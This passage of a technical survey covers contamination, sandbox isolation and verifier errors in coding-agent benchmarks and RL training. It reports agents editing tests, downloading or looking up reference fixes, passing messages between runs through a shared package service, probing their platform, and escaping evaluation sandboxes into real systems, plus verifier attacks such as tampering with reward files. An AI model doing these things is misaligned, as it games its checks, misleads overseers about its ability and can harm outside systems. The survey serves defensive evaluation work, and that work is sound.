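OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, though the issue doesn't ask for it by name. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, worked out that the code probably came from just before that, and expected the hidden tests to check the new behaviour.

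An equally able model that had never read Django's release notes might write a feature that works just as well but fail because it chose a different name for the parameter. The difference between the two models' scores would then measure what each had read.

On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score on Verified had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't claim that recall explains all 31, but even part of that advantage could change leaderboard rankings. If the designer puts the parameter's name in the prompt or rewrites the test to accept any name, both models can pass. Repairing strict tests therefore removes some of the benefit of contamination, though it doesn't help when a model remembers the entire fix.

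### Estimating the effect on scores

One way to estimate the effect is to look for copying in the patches agents submit. Compagna (2026) did this for the security company Endor Labs in *Recall, not reasoning*, using a benchmark that tests whether patches work and are secure. Of 182 confirmed cases of what the company counts as cheating, 137 were recall from training. The clearest signs were long comments identical to the original project's, copied typos, and catalogue numbers of vulnerabilities that the prompt never mentioned.

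After the review, the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code fell from 80.7% to 73.7% on function and from 23.5% to 14.5% on security. Compagna also corrected for leaked files and scoring errors, so recall accounts for only part of these drops. Treating recall as cheating is debatable. The prompt told agents to rely on their own reasoning, but a model may be unable to tell whether an idea comes from reasoning or memory. It might also have solved some of the disqualified tasks without recall. A model that rewords a fix it remembers will escape detection.

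*SWE Atlas* (2026) compares passing solutions with the reference solutions in its refactoring and test-writing tasks. It finds no cluster of near-identical patches, which makes word-for-word recall unlikely but doesn't rule out contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) suggests repeating a task in separate sessions, on the theory that a model will repeat an answer it memorised but vary one it reasoned out. This test is less informative for a one-line fix, which most programmers would write the same way every time.

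Chen and colleagues instead alter known tasks so that the model is less likely to recognise them. They reword the issue, rename the project's files, classes and functions, reorder the code within files, and rewrite the code near the bug without changing what it does. A layer between the agent and the repository does the renaming. The agent might see Django's `QuerySet` as `LedgerSuite`, and the layer translates the agent's commands back before running them. After reordering or rewriting code, they run the tests to confirm that the bug is still there and everything else still works.

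| Model and tasks | Solved, original | Solved, altered | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks with the strongest signs of contamination | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 8% |

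Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, the largest effect of the four changes. Rewording the issue did not change the two GPT models' scores but lowered DeepSeek's by two points.

The score may have fallen on Verified because altered code is harder to understand. `QuerySet` describes what the class does and `LedgerSuite` doesn't, so even a programmer who had never seen Django would prefer the original. Chen and colleagues respond that the alterations didn't lower the score on the 110 newer tasks. But the model solved only 19 of those (17.3%), so a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions is better evidence, since it rose by 76% on Verified and only 8% on the newer tasks.

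Even if memory explains the whole drop, much of that memory may be familiarity with Django rather than recall of the fix. In one Django task, the agent submitted the same patch for the original and altered code, but it took 37 actions on the original and 217 on the altered version, mostly because it had to find its way around.

*Memorize or Generalize?* (2025) describes a more thorough change. A model rewrites the solution so that it does something different, then writes a new description to match. A tested model that reproduces the old answer will fail. The method was designed for short programming problems. In a large repository, the designer would also need new tests and evidence that the new task is about as hard as the old one.

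### Choosing tasks the model hasn't seen

The most direct defence is to use bugs that developers fixed after the model's training data ends. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, uses pull requests from a six-month window and still recommends that future evaluations include only those merged after each model's training cutoff. Evaluators have to replace such a task set as new models appear, and two models tested on different sets are hard to compare.

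Lower scores on recent tasks also don't prove that the older scores were inflated. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports weaker results on newer tasks from SWE-rebench, but notes that most of them come from less popular projects. Liang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing old and new issues from the same projects.

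By contrast, the original SWE-bench paper found no link between a task's difficulty and the date of its fix, according to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025). That finding has little bearing on current models, because the best model in 2023 solved only about 2% of the tasks.

Private repositories protect tasks for longer, since their code isn't on the public web. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and 15.7% of those built from startups' private code. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of business codebases, but without public tasks of equal difficulty, nobody can tell how much of it comes from contamination. Keeping the code private also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faulty tests, and testing a hosted model still sends the code to the company that runs it.

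The 858 hidden tasks in Pro could allow a fairer comparison, because they resemble the public ones but come from different repositories. A model that does much better on the public tasks has probably been fitted to them. But the hidden tasks also come from public code, so similar scores on both sets wouldn't show that a model had never seen the fixes.

The evidence that Pro's copyleft licences reduce contamination is weak. Deng and colleagues don't test whether AI developers exclude copyleft code from training, and OpenAI's probe still found some contamination, so the licences didn't keep all of Pro out of training. Pro's lower contamination rate could equally be due to its longer fixes or less famous projects.

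Another precaution is a canary string, unique text that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that AI developers can find those files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for these strings and password protection for published tasks. Both depend on other people's cooperation, and neither protects a mined task very well, because the original pull request is still on GitHub without the string. A filter that removes the benchmark's copy will leave the fix in the training data.

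Newly written tasks avoid this problem because no earlier copy of the solution exists. OpenAI acknowledges that having experts write such tasks privately is expensive. DeepSWE's new tasks still use existing public repositories, so a model may know the surrounding code well. Once the tasks are public, later models can train on them.

### Whether exposure is enough to rebuild a program

In ProgramBench, an agent must recreate a compiled program without seeing its source code. All the programs are open source, so the models have probably read much of that code in training. *ProgramBench Vetted*, which presents a revised set of 50 tasks from Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, argues that this doesn't necessarily let a model reconstruct the program. It compares the problem to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B.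 Similarly, a model that has read a program's code may be unable to reproduce it from the program's behaviour.

Results from the original benchmark, in which none of the first nine models fully rebuilt a program, give this some support. Yang and colleagues compared the attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests with the original code. The models' versions had a median of 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the originals. A model reciting the source code would have stayed closer to it. Requiring a different programming language, another guard against recitation, had mixed effects.

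Epoch AI has similar evidence from MirrorCode, its benchmark for rebuilding programs. Models rebuilt several programs for which a check found no sign of memorisation, and failed to rebuild some for which it found signs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

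That also seems right for ProgramBench. A model that can't reproduce SQLite's code from memory may still have learned how its developers divided up the work or handled a difficult case, which could help it pass more tests. The argument is also much weaker for bug fixes, which can be a single line.

### Keeping training and evaluation repositories apart

A team that builds its own training tasks can prevent one source of contamination by keeping the repositories it uses for reinforcement learning out of its evaluation. Removing only the evaluation tasks from training isn't enough, because later versions of a repository contain earlier fixes. Suppose the evaluation includes the bill-splitter's lost-cent bug from April 2022, and a training task starts from the same project's code in June. That code already contains the fix and probably its test, and the agent may read both in many rollouts while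 working on something else.

Training only on earlier commits would exclude the fix, but the model would still learn the project's layout, naming habits and test conventions. The experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues suggest that this familiarity matters. A higher score after training might then reflect familiarity with Django rather than the general programming ability the team wanted to measure.

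The team should therefore assign each repository and its forks and copies to either training or evaluation before creating any tasks. The team won't find every copy by name alone. *SWE-PRBench* represents each pull request's content as a list of numbers and excludes any pull request whose similarity to known benchmark repositories exceeds 0.85. A similar check could also catch code copied between projects, though the right threshold depends on the data.

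Contamination can also distort training, even when training and evaluation use completely separate repositories. If a training task has a test like the one for `edit_only`, attempts that recall the name pass and equally good attempts that don't fail, so the algorithm rewards recall. Training tasks therefore need fair tests and checks for memorised solutions too.

Liang and colleagues tested commercial models whose training data is not public, so their results can't show how much familiarity came from reinforcement learning. A team could measure this by training two copies of a model on equal numbers of tasks, including tasks from the evaluation repositories for only one copy. The team would then compare the copies on tasks from those repositories and on tasks from projects that neither copy trained on.

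## Isolating the run and protecting the verifier

A harness runs code that nobody has reviewed, first while the agent works and again when the tests execute its patch. Researchers isolate this code so that files left by one rollout can't help or hurt the next, the agent can't influence its own verdict, and nothing it does affects systems outside the task.

A setup can achieve one of these aims and miss the others. A new container gives each rollout a clean start, but if the tests later run in the same container, the agent could already have altered the test runner. Running the tests in a separate container protects the test result, but the agent may still be able to reach someone else's server while it works.

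### What a container separates and what it shares

A container gives programs their own view of files, running processes and network connections, and it can cap their memory and processor time. But every container on a machine uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files, starts processes and sends network traffic. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape the container. A container also can't protect anything the operator connects to it, such as a shared folder, a password or an internal service.

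One way to reduce this risk is gVisor, software that puts a second kernel between the container and the host to handle most of the container's requests. Zarov and colleagues use it for their training environments. They trust only the gVisor kernel and services outside the sandbox, because their agents have administrator rights inside it and can rewrite almost any file there, including the compiler, the system libraries and the program that runs the agents' commands.

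But gVisor doesn't behave exactly like Linux. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with gVisor alone, then finding compatibility problems and subtle bugs in a growing number of tasks, including some that need several containers. The affected tasks moved to Kata Containers, which runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine.

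A virtual machine makes sense when the agent needs full control of a Linux system or the task involves attacking software. OpenAI now requires one for all high-risk or untrusted model code. For a bug fix in a small Python library, a container is probably enough if it holds no secrets and has no network connection.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) uses two Linux features, mount namespaces and chroot, instead of containers to give each task its own view of the file system. This helps each task start clean, but separating files doesn't by itself restrict network access or hide other processes.

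A sandbox that starts clean may still have to last a long time. As *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) explains, a training system keeps many sandboxes open at once and may pause a rollout while it updates the model. The agent's files have to persist through the pause, and the harness has to reconnect each rollout to the right sandbox.

### A protected scoring sequence

When the agent finishes, the harness can protect the verdict as follows:

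1. Stop the agent's processes, so that none can change files during grading.
2. Extract the agent's changes to the source code. Leave out compiled files, caches and edits to the tests.
3. Apply the changes in a fresh environment, started from an image that the agent has never been able to alter.
4. Rebuild the project from source as an unprivileged user, one without administrator rights. This ensures that the program under test matches the code, and the build itself may run commands that the agent wrote.
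5. Add the hidden tests.
6. Run the tests as the same unprivileged user, who can't replace the test runner or read stored answers.
7. Have a separate process decide the verdict and write it where that user can't.

Discarding test edits matters because agents often make them. Du and colleagues measured rates of 2.4% to 19.4% in their training system, LEGO-RL, before they added protections. Many of these edits may be harmless, since programmers are supposed to update tests, so ignoring the edits is fairer than penalising the agent.

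Using a fresh environment can also cause honest work to fail. If the agent installed a library in its own container but didn't add it to the project's list of dependencies, the library will be missing during grading. The instruction should therefore state that only changes to the repository count.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses a version of this sequence. In each of the benchmark's 69 tasks, an agent carries one codebase through 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter from one version of the language to the next. After each step, the harness copies the workspace into a separate verifier container instead of extracting a patch, and it can leave out compiled files. The verifier then rebuilds the program and runs it as an unprivileged user. The agent's code can start processes during the tests, so the verifier ends them before it computes the reward.

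Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own verifiers during development. The table shows some of the weaknesses they found in early versions:

| What was open | Result of the attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A background process could change the reward file | The step passed | Send the score through a channel that the agent's code can't write to |
| The workspace could supply a substitute test runner | The step passed | Make the verifier's own runner take precedence |
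| The program under test could read the expected outputs | 62 of 133 cases passed | Let only the administrator read them |
| A function could store its answers to repeated inputs | It appeared 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution | Change the inputs on every timed call |

Better isolation wouldn't have prevented the false speed-up, because the function stayed within its permissions. The test itself had to change.

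The sequence also does not fully protect ordinary unit tests. A Python test imports the agent's code into its own process, where that code could interfere with the results before they reach the protected file. The risk is lower when the verifier runs the program from outside, for instance through its command line, and compares the output in a separate process.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter separation. In its planned benchmark, a coding agent repairs a faulty program trained by reinforcement learning, such as one that controls a data centre's cooling. One container holds the agent's workspace and a server that runs the repaired program. A second container holds an unchangeable copy of the simulated data centre, sends requests to the server and calculates the score. Neither container has internet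 access.

With this design, the agent's code never runs beside the scorer. For the bill-splitter, the scorer could send a total and a number of people, then check the shares it gets back. The scorer can't identify which program is answering its requests, although Rachum and colleagues call the scoring tamper-proof. They published the design before running a pilot, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

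Zarov and colleagues bring the hidden tests into the sandbox where the agent worked, so they have to check for tampering. A server outside the sandbox requests a list of the compiler's files and the test inputs, with the time each last changed, and compares it with a list from before the agent started. They say an agent could in theory replace several of the tools that produce the list, though they haven't seen this happen. Scoring in a fresh environment avoids this problem.

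Even perfect isolation of the scorer doesn't prove that the agent wrote the program itself. In tasks that require writing a program from scratch, Zarov and colleagues found submissions that called an existing program to do the work or copied a library's code under another name. They had to repair 15 environments for faults of this kind. For Rust programs, they now check the source, dependencies and compiled binary for such shortcuts, and remove other languages' interpreters from the image.

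### Crashes, missing tests and timeouts

Suppose a patch makes the bill-splitter exit while the tests are loading. The log contains no failed tests because it contains no results at all, so a verifier that only looks for failures would pass the patch. A safer verifier keeps its own list of required tests and looks for a pass beside each name:

```python
def verdict(required_tests, results, finished):
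    if not finished:          # the run crashed or exceeded its time limit
        return 0
    return int(all(results.get(name) == "passed" for name in required_tests))
```

Zeng, Liu and Lin apply the same rule. A step in *Multi-step SWE* scores zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or if grading takes too long.

Discarding these attempts as inconclusive would make a crash better than a wrong answer in training. Under the GRPO calculation described earlier, if 16 of 32 attempts pass, each failed attempt gets −0.5. A discarded attempt gets no penalty, so training would push the model away from wrong patches but not from crashes. Zarov and colleagues similarly rejected a design that would have stopped grading with an error whenever an inner layer of isolation failed, because an agent could have disabled that layer to avoid being graded.

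The infrastructure causes some crashes, and scoring those as zero gives the model false feedback. Zarov and colleagues point out that these false zeros are related to what the agent does, so they don't average out. For example, if running a project's full test suite sometimes exhausts the sandbox's memory, false zeros will discourage agents from testing their work.

Du and colleagues gave infrastructure failures no weight in training, which removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts, depending on the harness. Excluding an attempt because its sandbox never started is safe, since the agent had no influence on the failure. They also excluded attempts that ran out of time, which is riskier because an agent can cause a timeout by working slowly, but they kept the verdict when an agent reached its limit on turns or text.

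A reasonable rule is to retry or discard an attempt that fails before the agent's first command, and to score later failures as zero unless the reference solution also fails on the same machine. The harness should record why each attempt failed. According to the records from one of Du and colleagues' runs, a fault in task setup let only 60 of 172 attempts reach the verifier. The resulting drop in average validation reward, from 0.556 to 0.150, looked like a collapse in the model's ability.

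### Controlling the network

The safest default is to block every network connection except the one to the model and store the project's dependencies in the image. Of the 69 *Multi-step SWE* tasks, 56 use this setup.

The agent shouldn't be able to change these restrictions. Du and colleagues enforce them in a sidecar, a separate container that runs beside the agent's and has privileges the agent lacks. Its rules can differ between setup, the agent's work and grading. Before they added the sidecar, agents downloaded the reference fix at a rate of 1.9%.

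Some tasks need packages that the designer couldn't predict. For these, the harness can send all traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards permitted requests and refuses the rest. Zarov and colleagues give each sandbox an ordered list of rules for websites, paths and types of request, ending with a rule that denies everything else. In a simplified notation, with the first matching rule deciding, the bill-splitter's list might be:

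```text
deny    all requests      split-bill and its forks on PyPI
allow   downloads only    all other packages on PyPI
deny    all requests      everything else
```

The proxy inspects the contents of encrypted connections, so it can block one package on PyPI, Python's public package registry, without blocking the whole registry, or allow downloads but not uploads. A refused request returns an error with the reason, so the agent isn't left waiting for a reply. The proxy can also log what a new rule would block, which lets designers test the rule before they enforce it.

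Setup often needs wider access than the agent should have, for instance to clone the repository. Zarov and colleagues therefore switch to stricter rules before the agent's first command. They also close every connection opened under the old rules, because one that stayed open could give the agent access that the new rules forbid.

An allow-list can still let the answer through. For projects written in Go, the public package service can supply any later commit of a repository, including the one with the fix, and forks (copies under other owners' names) may also contain it. Zarov and colleagues block the task's own project and its forks before they allow the rest of the service. For machine learning tasks, they allow model downloads but not dataset downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for both. These rules work only if the designer knows every name under which the fix is available.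 Jain calls the registry allow-list in Cursor's stricter harness a "best-effort" control.

A shared package service can also connect rollouts that should be separate. OpenAI found that agents in different runs had left one another messages through an internal package service, so the runs were no longer independent even though each agent had its own container. A service shared by many sandboxes should therefore be read-only for agents, or each rollout should have its own instance.

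Restrictions also block legitimate work. An agent can't read current documentation, fetch a trained model or use a library that the reference solution didn't need unless the designer allows for it. The 13 *Multi-step SWE* tasks that involve moving old software to newer frameworks keep public internet access. If a benchmark is meant to test how well agents find information, blocking the web also removes part of the task.

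Blocking network access can make a task impossible. OpenAI describes a training task from May 2026 that asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, although the agent had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended this, and the agent spent a long time looking for a way around the block. Designers can catch some of these tasks by having someone who hasn't seen the reference solution attempt them under the agent's network rules. Running the reference solution isn't enough, because it already contains whatever its author looked up.

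### Testing the isolation itself

In 2026, agents reached real systems from evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's technical report of August describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In July, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left internet access open, although the prompts told the models they had none. In a review of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until July. All these evaluations asked models to attack computer systems and ran without the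 usual safeguards, so they don't show how often an agent would reach real systems while fixing a bug.

Agents also probe the platform they run on during less specialised training. Zarov and colleagues saw this in 25 of their 147 environments, where agents tried, for example, to interfere with the program that ran their commands. In one environment built around hacking challenges, agents probed the platform in 23 of 146 sessions. The researchers found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

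A design document or a line in the prompt is therefore poor evidence that a sandbox is closed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal its problem sooner. Zarov and colleagues had a similar problem with an inner sandbox meant to restrict submitted programs during grading. It couldn't start under gVisor, so the grader silently ran the programs with full administrator rights. They discovered this only when a database server that was supposed to be written in Rust turned out to be running a Python program.

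The harness can check each purpose of isolation by attempting what should be impossible:

| Purpose | Attempt that should fail |
|---|---|
| Clean start | Leave a file and a running program in one rollout, then look for them in the next |
| Protected verdict | Read the expected outputs or write to the result file as the user who runs the tests |
| No outside effects | Connect to a public website, an internal service and another rollout's sandbox |

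These checks should use the same launch settings as the real run, because settings can vary between workloads, as OpenAI's network rules did. If a check fails before the agent starts, the harness can safely cancel the launch, since the agent can't have caused the failure. A correct solution should then go through the whole process to confirm that the restrictions haven't broken the task.

Passing these checks doesn't rule out an unknown flaw. For high-risk work, OpenAI now uses two independent layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster, so a single failure shouldn't open a path to the internet. It also plans to have its models regularly search for weaknesses, including in services the sandboxes rely on.

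### What isolation costs

Isolation takes little time compared with the agent's work. Du and colleagues timed 3,699 training attempts, which lasted about 15 minutes on average:

| Stage | Average time | Median | Slowest 1% take at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the sandbox | 21.6 s | 7.7 s | 275 s |
| Agent's work | 840.5 s | 708.4 s | 2,801 s |
| Verification | 35.9 s | 4.1 s | 929 s |

If starting a second sandbox for scoring took as long as starting the first, it would lengthen the average attempt by only about 2%. Slow verifications are a bigger problem, because one that takes 15 minutes can delay every attempt waiting for the same model update. Du and colleagues therefore set a separate time limit for each stage and let other attempts continue while a slow one runs.

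Most of the time saved comes from preparing the environment in advance. In Du and colleagues' tests, a sandbox started in about one second from a finished image, compared with 36 seconds when the harness built the image first. Verification was slower with the test tools packed into the image, taking a median of 3.8 seconds compared with 2.7 without them, but the researchers kept the tools there because the results were more reproducible.

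Images also take up storage and network capacity. LEGO-RL can start a container before the whole image has arrived and fetch the remaining parts when a program needs them. For 100 SWE-bench Verified images, this reduced network traffic from 21.6 GB to 1.6 GB and disk writes from 65.6 GB to 5.3 GB, but a program has to wait when it first reads a part that hasn't arrived. *SWE-MiniSandbox* needs only about 100 MB per environment, compared with about 1.5 GB for a compressed SWE-bench Pro image, though the tasks differ and it isolates runs less from the host.

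Another way to save time is to start the sandboxes used for scoring before any agent has finished. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for large training runs, reports that this shortened the wait for scoring but reserved more processor time. Its comparison runs did not show that training became faster overall. One possible reason is that the agent's own work took up 91% of the average attempt in Du and colleagues' timings.

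## What wrong verdicts do to scores and to training

When a verifier makes mistakes, the share of attempts it passes differs from the share that are correct. The difference depends on the model's true success rate, *p*; the share of its correct solutions that the verifier rejects, *b*; and the share of its wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, *a*.

### From the true success rate to the score

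A fraction *p* of the attempts are correct, and the verifier passes 1 − *b* of those. The other 1 − *p* are wrong, and the verifier passes *a* of those. The observed pass rate is therefore

*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A model that truly solves 80% of the tasks scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 65%. A model that solves 60% scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 15.

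The formula can also be written as *q* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*), so every gap is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.75. If the two models' results are independent, a benchmark needs about 80 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the original gap, but about 170 for the smaller one. These error rates are invented but not extreme, since Datacurve's comparison suggests that SWE-bench Pro rejects more than 24% of correct solutions.

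*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two small Qwen models that show a similar effect. The models have 4 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and neither had access to the network or to later commits. Before training, they were 6.9 points apart on the original SWE-bench Pro and 10.9 points apart on the repaired V2. After training, the larger model led by only 1.3 points on the original (39.6% to 38.3%) but by 10.5 on V2 (70.2% to 59.7%). The repair also clarified prompts and dropped tasks, so the models' true success rates probably changed too. But someone who saw only the original scores would have concluded that the two trained models were about equally good.

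### When models have different error rates

The formula holds for any single model, but using it to compare two models assumes that the verifier makes the same mistakes about both. That assumption fails when one model remembers or retrieves answers.

Suppose two models can each solve 60% of the tasks by themselves. The first scores 50%, as above. The second has memorized many of the names and messages the maintainers used, so the tests reject only 5% of its correct solutions. They also accept 5% of its wrong ones, so it scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. It leads by nine points without being better at programming. A designer who corrected its score using the first model's error rates would estimate its true success rate at 72%.

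Suppose a third model has the same ability but looks up the accepted fix for a quarter of the tasks it can't solve. Those fixes pass, which adds ten points, and its score is 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 59.5%. A model that solves 70% of the tasks without looking up fixes would score only 57.5%, so the leaderboard would rank it below the weaker model.

Liu and colleagues found that models differ in how often they exploit access to the network and the repository's history. They ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 60 SWE-bench Pro trials with both open. It passed 39 trials, and in 19 of those it had exploited this access, mostly by finding the commit with the fix. With both closed, it passed 30. Sixty trials are too few to estimate the inflation precisely, but the 19 cases clearly show that it happens. A 9-billion-parameter model exploited the access much less often, so leaving it open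 would have widened the gap between the two models' scores for reasons unrelated to programming.

Error rates can also differ between models without any recall or retrieval. In Rajan's audit, a stronger attacking model got wrong patches past the same tests on more than twice as many tasks as a weaker one. Those attacks were deliberate, but a stronger model's unintentional errors might also pass more often, because its incomplete patches get more of the behaviour right.

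### How a score can pass the apparent ceiling

Even a perfect model scores only 1 − *b*, which would be about 70% if *b* were the roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks that OpenAI estimates are broken. The best score in OpenAI's audit was higher, at 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks.

Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers in the audit judged 249 tasks broken, and low-coverage tests were the fault they named most often in about 69 of those. A model that solved all 482 sound tasks and passed all 69 low-coverage ones would score 75.4%. To reach 80.3%, it would also need to pass at least 36 of the other 180 broken tasks, where the main problem was a strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading prompt. Based on the investigator agents' verdicts, the minimum is 26 of 170.

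These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, it must have passed 84 of the 180, or almost half.

It could have done so because most of these tasks are unfair but not impossible. If a test accepts only one of two equally natural choices, an agent that picks at random passes half the time. An agent can often guess a function's name from the project's naming habits, remember it from training, or look up the pull request. The Cursor experiment is evidence that looking up solutions was part of the reason. After Cursor cut off access to the network and the history, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell to 73.0%, below the 75.4% that is the most a model could score without passing any unfair task. But Opus 4.8 presumably failed some sound tasks too, so it probably still passed some unfair ones.

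Most of the best score's rise from 23.3% could reflect better programming, because many sound tasks were still unsolved at that point. Above roughly 75%, a model can only score higher by passing more of the unfair tasks, so differences between the leading models may mostly reflect how well they guess, remember or search.

### What one wrong verdict teaches

Wrong acceptances matter more when a task is hard for the model. With the same error rates as before, a model that truly solves 80% of its attempts passes 65%, and only about 1.5% of those passes are wrong. If it solves 10%, it passes 12.5%, and 36% of those passes are wrong. Reinforcement learning also gives each pass the most weight on hard tasks.

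The variant of GRPO that CodeMidas used only subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. The result is called the group-relative advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the steps of an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

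Suppose eight agents try to repair the bill-splitter. Seven fail, but the weak tests accept the eighth agent's incomplete patch, which hands out only one spare cent. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The wrong patch gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. In general, if *k* of the eight attempts pass, each pass gets √((8 − *k*)/*k*) and each failure gets −√(*k*/(8 − *k*)).

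| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | None pass | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | None fail |

The fourth row shows how a false rejection can penalize a correct solution. Suppose seven agents give the spare cents to the first people in the list and one gives them to the last. If the test accepts only the first arrangement, the eighth solution gets −2.65 even though it is correct. Liu and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation in their own training, so a lone pass among eight gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The lone pass still has 1.75 times the weight of a pass in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times in the standard version.

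When every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the advantages are zero. The formula would divide zero by zero, so Liu and colleagues drop such groups. The model therefore learns nothing from an impossible task, but the attempts still use computing time. At the 15 minutes per attempt that Du and colleagues measured, eight attempts take about two hours of agent time. When a run's reward stays at zero, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, suggests first checking whether rewards vary within groups and whether the code that reads the answers works.

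A task that agents can pass by guessing does more harm than an impossible one. Suppose the hidden tests require a function name that the prompt omits, and an agent that does the work correctly chooses that name 5% of the time. If all eight agents write working code, there is a 34% chance that at least one guesses the name (1 − 0.95⁸). When this happens, usually only one agent has guessed it, and that agent gets +2.65 while the other seven are penalised despite writing working code.

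A group can also contain both a correct patch and a wrong one that passes. Both then get the same advantage, +1.73 if the other six fail, so the reward doesn't favor the correct one. Other groups have passing patches but no correct one to reinforce. In training runs with three small models, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that in 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was wrong according to a second test suite.

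A flaky test's mistakes partly average out, but a low-coverage suite accepts the same wrong patch every time. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which models tolerated random errors in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss, but argues that such results don't cover persistent errors.

Zhang also cites a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues in which the outcome of training depends on 1 − *a* − *b*, the same factor that shrinks gaps between scores. Training gradually removes wrong answers if the factor is positive and amplifies them if it is negative. For most test suites the factor is well above zero on average, but for a single task it may not be. The bill-splitter test that imports `_leftover_cents` rejected both correct patches and accepted the wrong one, so the factor is −1 for those three patches.

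### What happened when researchers trained on faulty tasks

The clearest effect in the published evidence comes from leaked solutions. Liu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model in containers that still held repository commits made after the task's starting point. The model looked at these commits in about 5% of attempts at step 10 and in 99% by step 200. Doing so raised average reward by about 0.30. Similar learning may explain the sudden jump in Poolside's run. Liu and colleagues point out that designers can correct an inflated benchmark score by fixing the harness, but have to retrain a model that has learned to look up solutions.

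Low-coverage tests have a less obvious effect, and the two experiments that isolate it disagree. Liu and colleagues started with 17,861 tasks from three public datasets, and every task had passed the two basic runs. An agent wrote plausible but wrong patches, ran the tests on them, and found tests that were too loose in 5,351 tasks (30%). One of these tasks is to fix a function in the image library Pillow that should invert every pixel but crashes on black-and-white images. The test that decides the reward calls the function on such an image but ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged gets full reward.

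Another agent then strengthened the tests, keeping the change only if the reference solution still passed and the starting code still failed. This gave 4,889 tasks with two versions of the tests. Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model once with each version. It reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates with the stronger tests, but never got above 55.5% in 350 updates with the original ones.

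Most of their comparisons use a single training run per condition, so part of the difference could be chance. In another of their runs, scores ranged from 56.5% to 62.0% across checkpoints between updates 220 and 380. But the model trained with stronger tests led at every checkpoint they compared, so chance is less likely to explain the whole gap. In a second experiment, a model trained on 7,500 tasks that had passed a stricter review also did better than one trained on 7,500 tasks that had mostly failed it, again at every checkpoint compared.

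Zhang found that training with extra tests had almost no effect. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 different tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems for 400 steps, five times with the original tests and five times with the extra ones. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main analysis and the margin for a meaningful difference (1.5 points). On problems kept out of training, the models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

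| | Zhang | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
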